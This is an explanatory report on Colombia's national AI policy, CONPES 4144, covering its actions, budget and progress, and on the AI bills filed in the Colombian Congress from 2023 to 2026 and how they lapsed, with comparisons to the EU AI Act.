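# Colombia's National AI Policy (CONPES 4144) and the AI Bills in Its Congress, 2023 to 2025

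## Policy documents, laws and the European model

Colombia has tried to govern artificial intelligence (AI) through national policy and legislation at the same time. On 14 February 2025 the national government adopted a policy, CONPES 4144, which assigns tasks to government bodies up to 2030. Between 2023 and 2025 members of Congress, and later the government, filed bills that would place duties on those who build or use AI systems. Several take their structure from the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

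Policies and laws have very different force in Colombia. Suppose a company in Bogotá buys software that ranks job applicants and marks down women who spent some years out of paid work. A policy can direct officials to work on the problem, but Congress has to pass a law to put a new duty on the company.

### What a CONPES document can order

The National Council for Economic and Social Policy is, roughly, the cabinet sitting as a planning body. Colombians use its Spanish acronym, CONPES, for both the council and the documents it approves. *Decreto 1869 de 2017* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 2017) sets its working rules. All ministers and the director of the National Planning Department (DNP) have a permanent vote, and none of them may send a delegate. Heads of administrative departments, which are executive bodies outside the ministries, vote on matters that concern their own work.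 A decision needs half the voting members plus one.

The decree does not list the President as a voter, although an older rule, *Decreto 2500 de 2005* (2005), had put the Council under the President's personal direction, and CONPES documents still print the President's name first. CONPES 4144, *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), names nineteen ministers on its membership page. Seven were acting ministers, including the heads of the Ministry of Information and Communication Technologies (MinTIC) and the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MinCiencias), which were to lead the policy.

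Any member of the Council can ask for a new document by giving reasons, and the DNP then coordinates the drafting. Under the 2017 decree, a policy document must include an action and monitoring plan that lists the actions, the body responsible for each, the completion period, the indicative funds and the variables for tracking progress. The responsible bodies report progress twice a year, with cut-offs on 30 June and 31 December. The DNP can make small adjustments by addendum, but the Council must approve a new document to change the objectives, scope, goals or recommendations.

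The decree defines the Council as an adviser to the national government, so "order" is a slightly strong word for its instructions to ministries. The decree gives the Council no power over private parties and sets no penalty for a ministry that misses a deadline. The documents close with recommendations in which the Council "requests" that ministries act. The funding amounts in the plan are estimates, and the annual budget may or may not cover them.

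Legal scholars have not fully settled how far a CONPES document binds even the ministries. In *El soft law en derecho administrativo y su control judicial en Colombia*, Martínez Jurado writes that lawyers regard administrative soft law in general as non-binding and therefore outside judicial review, though he thinks it should still have to respect legal principles. Herrera-Kit and Centeno (2025) studied CONPES documents in particular and found that legal rules strongly influence Colombian planning work, but they left open whether this makes the policies binding. This uncertainty concerns only government bodies and does not affect the legal position of private companies.

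In the hiring software example, a CONPES document could give the Ministry of Labour a year to study biased recruitment tools, or have MinTIC write guidance for employers. The company in Bogotá could ignore either one without breaking any rule, and it could be fined only if a law provided a basis for the fine.

### From CONPES 3975 to the draft of August 2024

Colombia's first AI policy, the *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial*, also covered digital transformation more broadly. CONPES approved it as document 3975 on 8 November 2019, under President Iván Duque. Three of its four aims dealt with digital technology in general: lowering barriers to its adoption, encouraging innovation and training people. The fourth was to prepare the country for the economic and social changes that AI would bring. The plan was estimated to cost 121,619 million pesos, roughly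 36 million US dollars at the time, with almost half of the spending planned for 2020.

The fourth aim had 21 actions, each with a responsible body and dates. MinTIC and the Presidency were to design an ethical framework for AI between January and November 2020. The Ministry of Labour had until December 2020 to study the effect of AI on jobs. The Presidency was to help supervisory agencies set up regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products under a regulator's supervision. The DNP was to report on the rules that affected the creation of an AI market and find out whether they held it back. None of the actions was to draft an AI law. The DNP's assignment suggests this was because the government in 2019 saw regulation mainly as a possible obstacle.

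The ethical framework came out in March 2021, four months late, with recommendations for the public sector. In the 2025 policy, CONPES conceded that the country still had no tools to encourage, verify or measure how those principles were applied, and noted that the framework predated the surge in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). CONPES 3975 expired in 2022. A mission of ten international experts worked on AI during 2021 and 2022 and produced three projects, but no successor policy.

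On 12 February 2024, MinCiencias presented an AI roadmap covering five areas: ethics and governance; education and research; emerging industries; data; and privacy, cybersecurity and defence. In its announcement, *Colombia ya cuenta con una Hoja de Ruta en Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the ministry said that it and MinTIC would ask the DNP for help turning the roadmap into a CONPES document, and that it hoped for approval in August 2024. The roadmap needed to become a CONPES document because a ministry cannot assign tasks and dates to other ministries.

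The main goal of the MinCiencias roadmap was for half of Colombia's organisations to have adopted AI by 2033. The figures behind that goal are weak. MinCiencias took 21% as the current rate of adoption, but that number is the 2019 figure from a series of IBM surveys. The ministry then justified the 50% target by comparing it with a Latin American average of 42%, but elsewhere in the roadmap 42% is the worldwide share of organisations implementing AI and the Latin American share is 47%. The 2023 survey also questioned IT professionals at managerial level or above, who are a poor guide to Colombian organisations in general. The roadmap's two modest proposals on regulation were more useful for what came later: sandboxes again, and research into rules for classifying AI systems as high-risk, a category central to the European law.

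The Departamento Nacional de Planeación (DNP) published a draft policy, *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), on 6 August 2024. The draft had a horizon of 2030 and six objectives, which the approved version kept. According to a footnote on the cover, the text did not commit the government to any of its actions or investments. This follows from the 2017 decree, under which only the published final version counts.

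The public had until 15 August to comment. On the day the draft appeared, nine organisations and a professor at the Universidad de los Andes asked the DNP to extend the period to 28 August. They pointed out that the government, which had announced its work on the document in January, had taken seven months to prepare it but was giving the public nine days to review it. One signatory had taken part in a consultation in May, but described it as narrow, with no room for the signatory's main concerns.

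It is unclear whether the DNP granted the extension. The introduction to the final policy lists more than 15 technical working sessions, 150 representatives of different sectors and over 200 proposed actions, but does not mention the comment period. These figures give little indication of how much participants influenced the policy. Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights organisation, described participants' experience of the country's consultations on AI regulation as between exclusion and discouragement. The Council approved the policy six months after MinCiencias's target date.

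### How a bill becomes law

Congress has two chambers, the Senate and the House of Representatives. A bill normally needs four debates, one in committee and one on the floor of the first chamber, then the same in the second. Before each debate, the legislators assigned to the bill publish a report, the *ponencia*, which proposes a text or recommends shelving the bill. The Constitution requires at least eight days between the committee and floor debates in each chamber, and at least fifteen between approval in one chamber and the start of debate in the other. If the chambers approve different texts, a conciliation committee drafts a common one for both to vote on. The President then signs the bill or returns it with objections.

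Many bills lapse without any vote against them because they run out of time. The legislative year runs from 20 July to 20 June. Under article 190 of Law 5 of 1992, which governs congressional procedure, an ordinary bill carries over into the next legislative year only if it has passed its first debate in one of the chambers. Otherwise the secretariat archives it, and its sponsors have to file it again and start over. Congress may not consider any bill in more than two legislative years. A committee can therefore end a bill by never scheduling a debate on it.

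A statutory law (*ley estatutaria*) is harder to pass. The Constitution requires one to regulate fundamental rights and a few other subjects, such as the administration of justice. An absolute majority of each chamber's members must approve the bill, while an ordinary bill usually needs only a majority of those voting. The Constitutional Court then reviews the text before the President signs it. All four debates must also take place within a single legislative year, so a statutory bill cannot use the carry-over rule. The waiting times alone add up to 31 days, which gives a bill filed in late May practically no chance of passing.

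Whether an AI law must be a statutory law or can be an ordinary one is debatable. Rules on automated decisions affect privacy, equality and due process, which are fundamental rights in Colombia. But the Constitutional Court reads the statutory requirement narrowly, and allows an ordinary law to affect a fundamental right so long as it does not regulate the core of that right or attempt to regulate it comprehensively. An ordinary law can pass faster and with fewer votes, but the Court may later strike it down for having taken the wrong form. Colombia's general data protection law, Law 1581 of 2012, is a statutory law. It already covers the applicants' personal data in the hiring example, and lets the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, the country's data protection and consumer authority, fine a company up to 2,000 monthly minimum wages. An AI law could go further, for instance by requiring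 the employer to test the ranking software for bias or by giving rejected applicants a right to human review.

The President can speed up any bill with a message of urgency, which gives the chamber concerned thirty days to decide. The government can also ask the committees of the two chambers to hold a joint first debate, which reduces the number of debates from four to three and removes the fifteen-day wait between chambers. Urgency changes the order of business, but the bill still needs a majority to pass.

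### The European model

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is risk-based. Its duties grow with the harm an AI system could do in its particular use, so the same technique can face almost no rules in a video game and heavy regulation in a hospital. Lawyers usually present the Act as having four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; reading employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use the system for this purpose |
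| High risk | Recruitment, credit scoring, school admissions, safety components of certain products | Controls before sale and during use |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must learn that they face a machine or artificial content |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, most video games | Almost no new duties |

The tiers overlap a little. A chatbot that interviews job applicants can be high-risk and still owe them notice that it is a machine.

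General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fit badly into this scheme because nobody can list their uses in advance, so the Act gives them separate rules. Their developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

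The EU AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems between the provider, who develops the system or places it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. The Act lists software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt unless they profile individuals, as ranking software does. Before the first sale, the provider must set up risk management for the product's whole life, examine the training data for bias, document the design, and build in logging and a means of human oversight. The employer, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system is in use. Some deployers, chiefly public bodies, banks that score credit and certain insurers, must also assess the system's impact on fundamental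 rights, but ordinary private employers do not have to.

Fines follow the same gradation. For a prohibited practice, a company can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds 500 million euros. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3%. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The Act also applies to a Colombian developer that sells its ranking software in Spain.

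The duties in the EU AI Act take effect in stages. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most of the rest was due on 2 August 2026, including the high-risk duties for recruitment and other listed uses, and the duties for AI inside already regulated products were to follow a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 at the latest for products, largely because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. Whether a European employer must meet the high-risk duties in late 2026 therefore depends on what the European Parliament and the member states decided about the proposal.

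## What CONPES 4144 sets out to do, who must do it and what it costs

CONPES 4144 aims to build Colombia's capacity to research, develop, adopt and use AI ethically and sustainably, so that the technology drives social and economic change by 2030. The Departamento Nacional de Planeación (DNP) listed 106 actions under six specific objectives. Each action has a lead body, and nearly all have an end date. MinTIC leads about a quarter of the actions, MinCiencias and the DNP lead about ten each, and the Administrative Department of the Presidency (Dapre) leads six. Other bodies lead the rest, including the Ministry of Sport, the national statistics office and the Caro y Cuervo language institute.

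None of the 106 actions is to draft a general AI law, so little had changed in that respect since 2019. The plan also names no AI regulator, and the government did not propose one until its bill of May 2025. A large share of the actions end in a document, such as a strategy, study, guide or set of recommendations, so a ministry can complete them on time without much changing outside the ministry.

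### Governance, ethics and risks

The first objective is to strengthen the governance of AI and the application of ethical principles. During 2025, Dapre was to define and put into practice a governance model setting out who coordinates, monitors and evaluates AI policy. It was then to establish the model in a legal instrument, though the plan does not specify what type. The model must at least cover how the government will measure the policy's effect on fundamental rights, how well the model is working and how the regions take part in it. MinCiencias was also to create a National Advisory Council of AI Experts in 2025 to advise the government on research, guidelines and programmes, without the power to make decisions.

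Dapre was also to "draw up and/or adopt" rules, ethical guidelines or codes of good practice for national public bodies in 2025. Either a binding rule or a voluntary code would satisfy this wording. MinCiencias was to write recommendations for companies, universities and private research centres. The DNP is to write a strategy for local governments between 2028 and 2030.

The DNP grouped these ethics actions under a heading about checking whether organisations apply ethical principles, which CONPES had identified as a gap in the 2021 framework. But none of the three actions under it sets up a body to do the checking, so the gap mostly remains.

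The fifth objective, on identifying and reducing risks, has 21 actions. By 2028, MinTIC must update the standards for reporting digital security incidents that involve AI, and each public body must then run its own system to monitor and analyse these incidents. The Ministry of Labour is to study how digital technology affects different occupations by 2026, and to run a strategy until 2030 for workers whose tasks AI automates. The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce was to recommend in 2025 how to keep data protection law up to date, and from 2026 it must publish a yearly report on the harm AI does to privacy. Other actions cover intellectual property, mental health, energy use and deepfakes that target women.

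For the company in Bogotá that uses biased hiring software, the policy mainly offers voluntary recommendations. The incident standards apply to public bodies and concern security failures, so they would not help the rejected applicants. Software that marks down women may be working as its developer built it, without any security failure.

The plan does not address elections. The DNP's draft had already drawn this criticism in the Multi-actor Working Group (*Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor*), a forum on AI regulation that the universities of Los Andes and Externado have run since October 2023. According to Universidad de los Andes' *Relatoría/Memorias de la Sexta Mesa Multiactor sobre Regulación de IA en Colombia*, the group devoted its sixth session to AI and democracy, with support from Fundación Corona and the Registraduría, which organises Colombia's elections. Universidad de los Andes' *Resumen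 de la sexta mesa multiactor sobre regulación de IA en Colombia*, a machine-generated summary, records the criticism that the draft ignored the democratic side of AI, including its possible effects on elections.

The approved action plan did not fix this. Its closest action is a Dapre campaign, running from 2028 to 2030, to help people judge false information produced with AI. The campaign starts after the presidential election of 2026 and the local elections of 2027. New rules for election campaigns would need a law, but the policy could have asked for a study or for training of election officials, as it did for museums and libraries.

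The Working Group returned to the policy three months after its approval. Its ninth session, on 21 May 2025, was about the regulatory challenges of governing AI under CONPES 4144, and Viviana Morán, the DNP's deputy director for government and international affairs, was scheduled to open it (Universidad de los Andes, *Retos regulatorios para la Gobernanza de la IA en Colombia*, 2025). The group held the session with a network on good regulatory practice, whose theme that year was regulators' own use of AI.

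### Infrastructure, research, skills and adoption

The second objective covers technological infrastructure and data. Ten of its 30 actions concern connectivity, and most of those are rules, studies or guides, many about radio spectrum. MinTIC has until 2027 to design and carry out a strategy for regional data and computing centres, with secure space, equipment, staff and funds, and attention to energy and water use. MinCiencias has until the end of 2026 to produce an instrument that "enables or accelerates" hyperscale data centres, the very large facilities in which companies train and run AI models, but the plan does not commit the state to building one. These centres are to use renewable energy and as little water as possible.

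Dapre is to set up a data trust by 2026, a shared service that would let people move their personal data from one company to another. MinTIC was to write a guide for public bodies on synthetic data, artificial data that imitate real records. The statistics office has until 2028 to work on making data more representative of different groups. Of the plan's actions, this comes closest to addressing the cause of the bias in the hiring example, but a private vendor may train its software on data the statistics office never sees.

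The third objective, research, has only six actions. MinCiencias is to arrange a joint funding call for AI projects by universities, research centres and companies, support regional research hubs until 2029, and propose that AI projects get priority for research tax benefits. The fourth objective, skills and public understanding, includes national training service courses that match employers' needs, AI literacy programmes and a "mission" to bring digital technology into the education system, all running to 2030.

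A more basic obstacle to the plans for schools is that 21,343 school sites in the country have no internet and 5,450 have no electricity, as the columnist Harold Castilla Devoz pointed out in Semana's *Colombia tiene documentos sobre IA, lo que no tiene es una política* (2026). CONPES 4144 includes an action to better target deliveries by the state programme that supplies computers to schools, but schools without electricity can make little use of the computers.

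The sixth objective is to get public bodies, companies and regions to use AI. Its 29 actions range from tools that predict how climate events will damage roads to a plan for AI in the National Library. The Ministry of Health is to develop systems to plan chronic disease prevention and to distribute medicines in rural areas. The Ministry of Mines and Energy has five actions, including one to monitor wholesale electricity prices.

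The policy's actions sometimes do not closely match the problems they are meant to address. For the justice system, the DNP cited a congestion rate of 58.2%, meaning that courts resolve only 42 of every 100 cases they receive or have pending. The corresponding action is to add AI to LegalApp, a government tool that guides people through legal procedures and can give them a finished document to use. This could help people without a lawyer, but it may well add to the courts' backlog by making claims easier to file.

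### The budget

The Departamento Nacional de Planeación put the cost of the whole policy at 479,273 million pesos, roughly 115 million US dollars at the exchange rate of February 2025.

| Objective | Actions | Cost, millions of pesos | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and ethics | 6 | 634 | 0.13% |
| Infrastructure and data | 30 | 284,148 | 59.3% |
| Research and innovation | 6 | 11,160 | 2.3% |
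| Skills and public understanding | 14 | 18,522 | 3.9% |
| Risk mitigation | 21 | 7,759 | 1.6% |
| Use and adoption | 29 | 157,050 | 32.8% |
| Total | 106 | 479,273 | 100% |

The total is almost four times the estimate for the 2019 policy, without adjusting for inflation or for the longer period it covers. It averages about 80,000 million pesos, or some 19 million dollars, a year over six years. The roughly 69 million dollars for the infrastructure objective would not pay for a single hyperscale data centre, so the plan depends on private investors to fund those.

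The total is the sum of what each responsible body estimated it would need for its actions. The money is to come from the national budget, and each body must find its share within its sector's medium-term spending limits. AI actions therefore compete with a body's other work every year and are at risk when its budget is cut. MinCiencias's budget, for example, fell from about 267,000 million pesos in 2025 to little more than 120,000 million in the draft budget for 2026, according to Castilla Devoz in Semana. The final figure may have been different, but a ministry facing a cut of that size has little reason to protect new commitments first.

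The small share of the budget for governance and ethics, 634 million pesos, is not by itself good evidence that the government neglected rules. Writing a decree or an ethics code mostly takes the time of officials already on the payroll, while computers and networks are expensive everywhere, so even a government devoted to regulation would spend far more on technology than on rules. The categories also overlap a little. For example, Dapre's guidelines on the safe use of AI in public bodies fall under risk mitigation.

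The six governance actions have a budget of 634 million pesos over six years, or about 8.8 million a month, roughly six times the 2025 minimum wage. This may be enough to draft documents and hold the expert council's meetings. It would not pay for the more costly work of inspecting AI systems, investigating complaints or testing software for bias. The budget fits what the six actions require, but they do not include enforcement.

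### Tracking, and what the government delivered by late 2026

The half-yearly progress reports run from June 2025 to December 2030. The policy's text gives the total as eight, but the table beneath it lists twelve, which is correct for six years. The approved version has other signs of hurried editing. It still calls the action plan a "preliminary proposal" and says MinCiencias will create the expert council "between 2025 and 2025".

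The early reports matter because many actions are due early, despite the policy's long horizon. About twenty were due in 2025, and the responsible bodies should have finished a little under half of all 106 by the end of 2026. Three reporting cut-offs had passed by late 2026. The Council had asked the DNP to collect and publish progress information, but Castilla Devoz wrote in August 2026 that there was no public progress report on the policy. Ministries may still have reported to the DNP, but people outside the government can't use unpublished reports to check progress.

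Without a published report, it is hard to establish whether Dapre fixed the governance model in a legal instrument or whether MinCiencias set up the expert council. ESAP (2026), the state's school of public administration, describes a DNP initiative called Renadia, a national data analytics network through which public bodies share projects and training. This fits the DNP's 2025 task of building such a network, so that action at least seems to have produced something.

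The clearest progress is in public procurement. CONPES 4144 gave the national procurement agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente, until the end of 2026 to issue legal guidelines for buying technology that includes AI. In July 2026 the agency published *Diagnostico sobre la Contratacion Publica de Soluciones Tecnologicas que incorporan Inteligencia Artificial*, a study of how the state buys such technology. Its opening description of AI's benefits comes from CONPES 4144. By 27 November, the agency had released draft rules for comment.

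The draft would require permanent human supervision of AI systems in public contracting and a classification of systems by how critical they are, according to Semana's *Así es como el gobierno utilizará la IA para facilitar las contrataciones* (2026). It also includes data controls and a bank of standard contract clauses. Colombia had no general AI law, so the agency based the draft on data protection and transparency laws, Constitutional Court rulings, directives from supervisory bodies and CONPES 4144. Semana also lists a "2026 guide" among these sources without naming its author, and it may or may not be MinTIC guidance for public bodies.

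A policy document can also reach private companies indirectly through procurement. A vendor that wanted to sell the Bogotá employer's ranking software to a ministry as well would have to accept the clauses in the contract, and could lose money by breaking them. This can happen only if the agency issues the final version and contracting bodies use the clauses. In late November, the agency had about a month left to meet its deadline.

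### The government that took office in August 2026

President Abelardo de la Espriella took office in August 2026, with more than four years of the policy still to run. In his inaugural speech he promised to give priority to education in AI, programming, data science and robotics, but Castilla Devoz noted in Semana that he gave no figure, target or budget. Castilla Devoz argued that Colombia has documents on AI but no policy, because a policy "decides and pays", though he did not blame the government, which was then 12 days old. His argument is a little unfair to CONPES 4144, which decides a good deal about who should do what, but he has a point about funding.

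On 18 September, De la Espriella appointed David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nu, as his main AI adviser, an unpaid post, according to ABC Color's *De la Espriella nombra al CEO de Nu como su asesor* (2026). The President said he wanted Colombia to be the first "AI-native" country in Latin America and that AI would become state policy. Vélez and his team are to present a project for this, according to Radio Santa Fe's *De La Espriella proyecta convertir a Colombia en el primer país* (2026). The stated aims are a smaller and cheaper state, an education system that prepares young people for the new technology, and social programmes that reach the people who need them. Las2orillas' *Cuál será el cargo de David Vélez, el cerebro de Nubank* (2026) described his task by October as simplifying procedures, digitising public services and promoting AI within the government.

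Much of this overlaps with the sixth objective of CONPES 4144, and the education plans overlap with the fourth. But Radio Santa Fe reported no mention of the existing policy in the President's announcement, and it is not yet clear whether his government will keep, amend or replace it. The emphasis has moved towards efficiency. Governance and ethics, the cheapest part of the 2025 policy, were not among the aims De la Espriella listed in September.

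A government that loses interest in the policy can let the deadlines pass without repealing it. Dapre's actions are especially vulnerable because they depend on the President's own office. The procurement agency, at least, was still citing CONPES 4144 as a basis for its work more than three months after the change of government.

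## The AI bills filed since 2023 and what became of them

Congress has not passed a general AI law. Since 2023, its members and the government have filed several bills to create one, along with many on narrower subjects. Nearly all the bills filed before July 2026 lapsed. The clearest exception raised the penalty for using AI to impersonate someone.

The number of bills depends on which ones are counted. Botero Arcila (2024), in *Regulación de inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, found at least four bills to regulate AI since 2023. Broader counts, which probably include bills that only touch on AI, reached 23 in May 2025 and 28 in March 2026. The March figure covers only pending bills, not those that had already lapsed. Sponsors often refiled the same proposal under a new number, so there were fewer distinct proposals than bills.

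| Bill | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 200/2023 House | General duties and limits on use | Lapsed; filed again in August 2024 without becoming law |
| 059/2023 Senate | Principles for government policy | Passed its first debate, then lapsed |
| 130/2023 Senate | AI at work | Awaiting first debate in early 2024; similar bill filed in July 2026 |
| 156/2023 House | New data protection rules | Awaiting first debate in early 2024; never became law |
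| 225/2024 Senate | Impersonation with AI | Became Law 2502 of 2025 |
| 442/2025 Senate | Government bill | Lapsed in June 2025 |
| 043/2025 Senate | Government bill, second filing | Lapsed in June 2026 without a debate |
| 042/2025 Senate | Promotion of AI | Lapsed in June 2026, one vote short in committee |

### General frameworks with limits on use

Bill 200/2023 House was the strictest of the early bills. It would have banned some uses of AI and created a supervisory body. The law firm Pérez-Llorca compared four bills and found that only this one had its own system of penalties. Developers and users of AI would have had to register their models, publish an assessment of the risks to fundamental rights and obtain people's consent to those risks. Employers that cut jobs because of AI would have had to move the affected workers to positions at least as good.

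The bans and risk assessments resemble those in the EU AI Act, but the consent rule and job guarantee go beyond it. The consent rule would have done little for the job applicants in Bogotá, since anyone who refused consent could lose the chance to apply.

By mid-2024 the text had changed. Botero Arcila, a law professor and co-founder of the rule-of-law foundation FEDe Colombia, reviewed a version that sorted AI projects into four levels of risk, from none to high. Developers and users would classify their own projects, adopt risk and ethics manuals, arrange audits and check the effects on human rights.

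She praised the bill's treatment of bias. It distinguished "fair" bias, which rests on legitimate differences between groups or deliberately corrects an injustice, from "unfair" bias, which discriminates without justification. The distinction is useful because any ranking software has to treat people differently. Preferring applicants who hold a required licence would be fair. Marking down women for years out of paid work would probably be unfair, although the vendor might argue that recent experience is a legitimate difference.

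Botero Arcila's main objection was that the bill covered too much and defined too little. It applied to anyone who designed, operated or implemented an AI project for use in Colombia, so even a student running an automated data analysis could fall under it. It gave no clear criteria for its four risk levels and did not make clear whether low-risk projects had fewer obligations than high-risk ones. The bill borrowed the European tiers without their list of high-risk uses, which largely defeated the tiers' purpose of leaving harmless systems alone. She also found principles such as "gender equity" and "inclusion" too vague to apply, and suggested referring to existing constitutional rights instead.

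She added that Colombia had few reported AI incidents and a fragile technology industry, so heavy rules could do more harm than good. The point about incidents is weaker than the rest because, as she explains herself, it can be hard to tell that an AI system has discriminated, and applicants whom the software ranks low would seldom know enough to complain. But her objection to the bill's scope doesn't depend on the number of incidents.

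Botero Arcila proposed that Congress require documentation and risk assessments only in designated sensitive areas, such as justice, public security, education and health. Elsewhere, businesses would only have to disclose that they use AI with consumers, while public bodies would have to give a fuller explanation. The sponsors do not appear to have answered her publicly. They filed the bill again on 6 August 2024, the month after her paper came out. As a statutory bill, it had to pass within one legislative year, and it failed to do so both times.

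### Principles and promotion

Bill 059/2023 Senate mostly directed the government to make policy. It set out principles such as human authority and the common good, and provided for ethics codes and a register of AI developments. A new commission would approve institutions' requests to develop or use AI and draft technical regulations. The bill banned certain activities, but little else in it came from the European model.

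Botero Arcila liked that the bill left technical questions to the executive, which can consult experts and adapt rules to each sector, but she thought it was too broad and too vague. The commission's power of approval could have covered a great many sectors, and the bill left the requirements on explaining AI decisions to "national or local" policies without naming who would write them. The bill had passed its first debate by early 2024 but did not complete the process by June 2025, when its two-year limit expired.

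Bill 042/2025 Senate was even more clearly about promoting AI. It provided for a National AI Council, incentives, centres of excellence and pilot projects. Senators Ana Paola Agudelo, Carlos Guevara, Manuel Virgüez and Esteban Quintero filed it with Representative Irma Luz Herrera. Guevara and Quintero also wrote the committee report, *Informe de ponencia para primer debate del Proyecto de Ley número 42* (Gaceta del Congreso, 2025). Guevara told the Senate's Sixth Committee, which handles technology, that the bill did not aim to regulate, according to the minutes (Gaceta del Congreso, 2026).

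The bill placed some obligations on AI developers and distributors, and the rapporteurs accepted an amendment that made these depend on each party's role and control over the system. Other amendments added a risk-based approach as a principle but limited the Council to giving advice, with no staff of its own and no power to inspect, punish or issue binding rules. The bill would have had little practical effect on the company in Bogotá.

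Guevara also objected to copying European rules, saying Europe was already moving away from them. He was partly right, since the Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk duties, but that is far from abandoning them.

### Single subjects

Bill 130/2023 Senate best fits the hiring example. It would have required employers to tell people when they used algorithms in selection, make sure that human judgement prevailed in performance reviews, train their staff and protect workers' data. The bill put these duties on the employer, who may have no way to find out how the ranking works, whereas the EU AI Act gives many of the duties to the software's developer. It would have created a supervisory body but no special penalties.

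Bill 091/2023 Senate was even narrower. It required anyone who used generative AI in business or academic work to disclose which type they had used and for what purpose. In early 2024 both bills were still waiting for a first debate.

Bill 156/2023 House would have replaced the data protection law. Companies using AI would have had to prioritize anonymizing personal data, build privacy into their designs and assess the impact on privacy. The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce would have kept a list of prohibited AI technologies. This resembles the European bans, except that a regulator would write the list and could presumably change it without Congress. The bill never became law. A later data protection reform, Bill 274/2025 House, reached a report for its second debate, but Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC Edición No. 16* (2026) does not include it among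 the technology bills that continued into the 2026–27 legislative year.

Bill 225/2024 Senate was much narrower. It amended the Criminal Code's article on impersonation to make the use of AI an aggravating factor, and it became Law 2502 in July 2025. A court can now increase the fine for impersonation by up to a third if the offender used AI. The law has no counterpart in the EU AI Act, which mainly regulates AI systems and the companies behind them.

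Other narrow bills did well. Senator Ana María Castañeda and Alfredo Deluque proposed adding AI and programming to the school subject of technology and computing, and by August 2026 their bill had passed its fourth debate, according to Externado. A bill to promote the electronics and semiconductor industry had also passed all its debates and was awaiting the President's signature. But two narrow bills, one on protecting children from AI (384/2025 House) and one on AI in public administration (417/2025 House), are absent from Externado's list of surviving bills.

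### The government bill and the attempt at a single text

Because so many of the bills overlapped, members of both chambers set out in 2024 to merge them through a bicameral commission on AI. Such an ad hoc commission can hold meetings and suggest a common text, but the permanent committees still have to debate and vote on it. The commission seems to have started slowly or needed a second start, because Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC Edición No. 10* (2025) lists the installation of a bicameral AI commission among the events of late 2025.

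By then the government had its own bill, Minciencias' *Por medio del cual se regula la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (2025), whose cover letter to the Senate is dated 7 May 2025, six weeks before the end of the legislative year. The bill became 442/2025 Senate, although some law-firm notes call it 422. The Gaceta del Congreso printed one committee report dated 16 June, *Informe de ponencia para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley número 442* (2025), and another dated 18 June. The legislative year ended on 20 June, and the bill lapsed.

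The government tried again on 28 July with a new version of the bill, now numbered 043/2025 in the Senate and 324/2025 in the House. The ministers of science, education and ICT and 29 members of Congress signed it, according to the committee report in the Gaceta del Congreso (2025). Its four risk levels come explicitly from the EU AI Act.

This time the sponsors had almost a full year, and on 8 September they asked for a message of urgency. Externado reported that the bill received the message and permission for the two Sixth Committees to debate it jointly. The House committee still did not appoint its rapporteur until 18 November. The joint report, dated 4 December, recommended approval. The gazette published it on 12 December, just before the Christmas recess.

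Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC Edición No. 11* (2026), which covers events up to 10 April, records no step on the bill after the December report. The Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor (2026), or Multi-actor Working Group, sent the committees a collective comment on the bill on 26 March.

Bill 043 lapsed in June 2026 without passing a first debate, and it is not on Externado's list of bills that continued into the new legislative year. According to Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos*, a bill combining more than thirteen AI initiatives lapsed on 19 June without a vote. That bill was almost certainly 043, because senators had voted on 042 ten days earlier. Lozano (2026) likewise writes in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* that Congress let the only bill to set rules for AI lapse without debate or vote. Calling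 it the only one is fair if one accepts Guevara's view that 042 was not meant to regulate.

### How bill 042 fell one vote short

Bill 042 came much closer to surviving. It was on the Senate committee's agenda for 2 June 2026, but only five of its thirteen senators were present when the secretary checked the quorum, and the committee needed seven. The chair, Álex Flórez, said several members were busy with the presidential election.

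On 9 June twelve senators attended. They approved a rice festival as national heritage and a bill on sports guidance in schools, and then turned to AI. The first vote on the committee report drew six votes in favour and none against, one too few for a valid decision. After a short recess Senator Julio Elías Vidal arrived, and the report passed with seven votes. The committee still had to approve the articles, but Elías Vidal left after a phone call, according to a colleague, and the vote on the articles again drew only six.

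The five others who had attended earlier but did not vote were Álex Flórez, Pedro Flórez, Sandra Ramírez, Sandra Jaimes and Robert Daza. All five had sponsored the government bill, and Pedro Flórez was its Senate rapporteur.

The senators who stayed blamed the government. Guido Echeverri suspected the "malicious hand" of the science minister, and Quintero said the government had called senators away because the bill was not its own. He also said ministry advisers had helped sink an earlier AI bill of his on the Senate floor in the same way. Both men opposed the government, and the presidential runoff was twelve days away, so their account warrants some caution. The minutes do not record why the five stopped voting, but given who they were, a coincidence is hard to believe.

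The committee suspended the vote, hoping to finish the next day. It did not complete the first debate before the legislative year ended, and Bill 042 lapsed as well.

### Why the general bills failed

Procedure explains how the bills failed, but only partly why. The government filed Bill 442 too late, which is enough to explain its failure. But Bill 043 had eleven months and a message of urgency, and the bill on technology in schools got through four debates in the same legislative year, so the committees had time to debate an AI law if they had wanted to.

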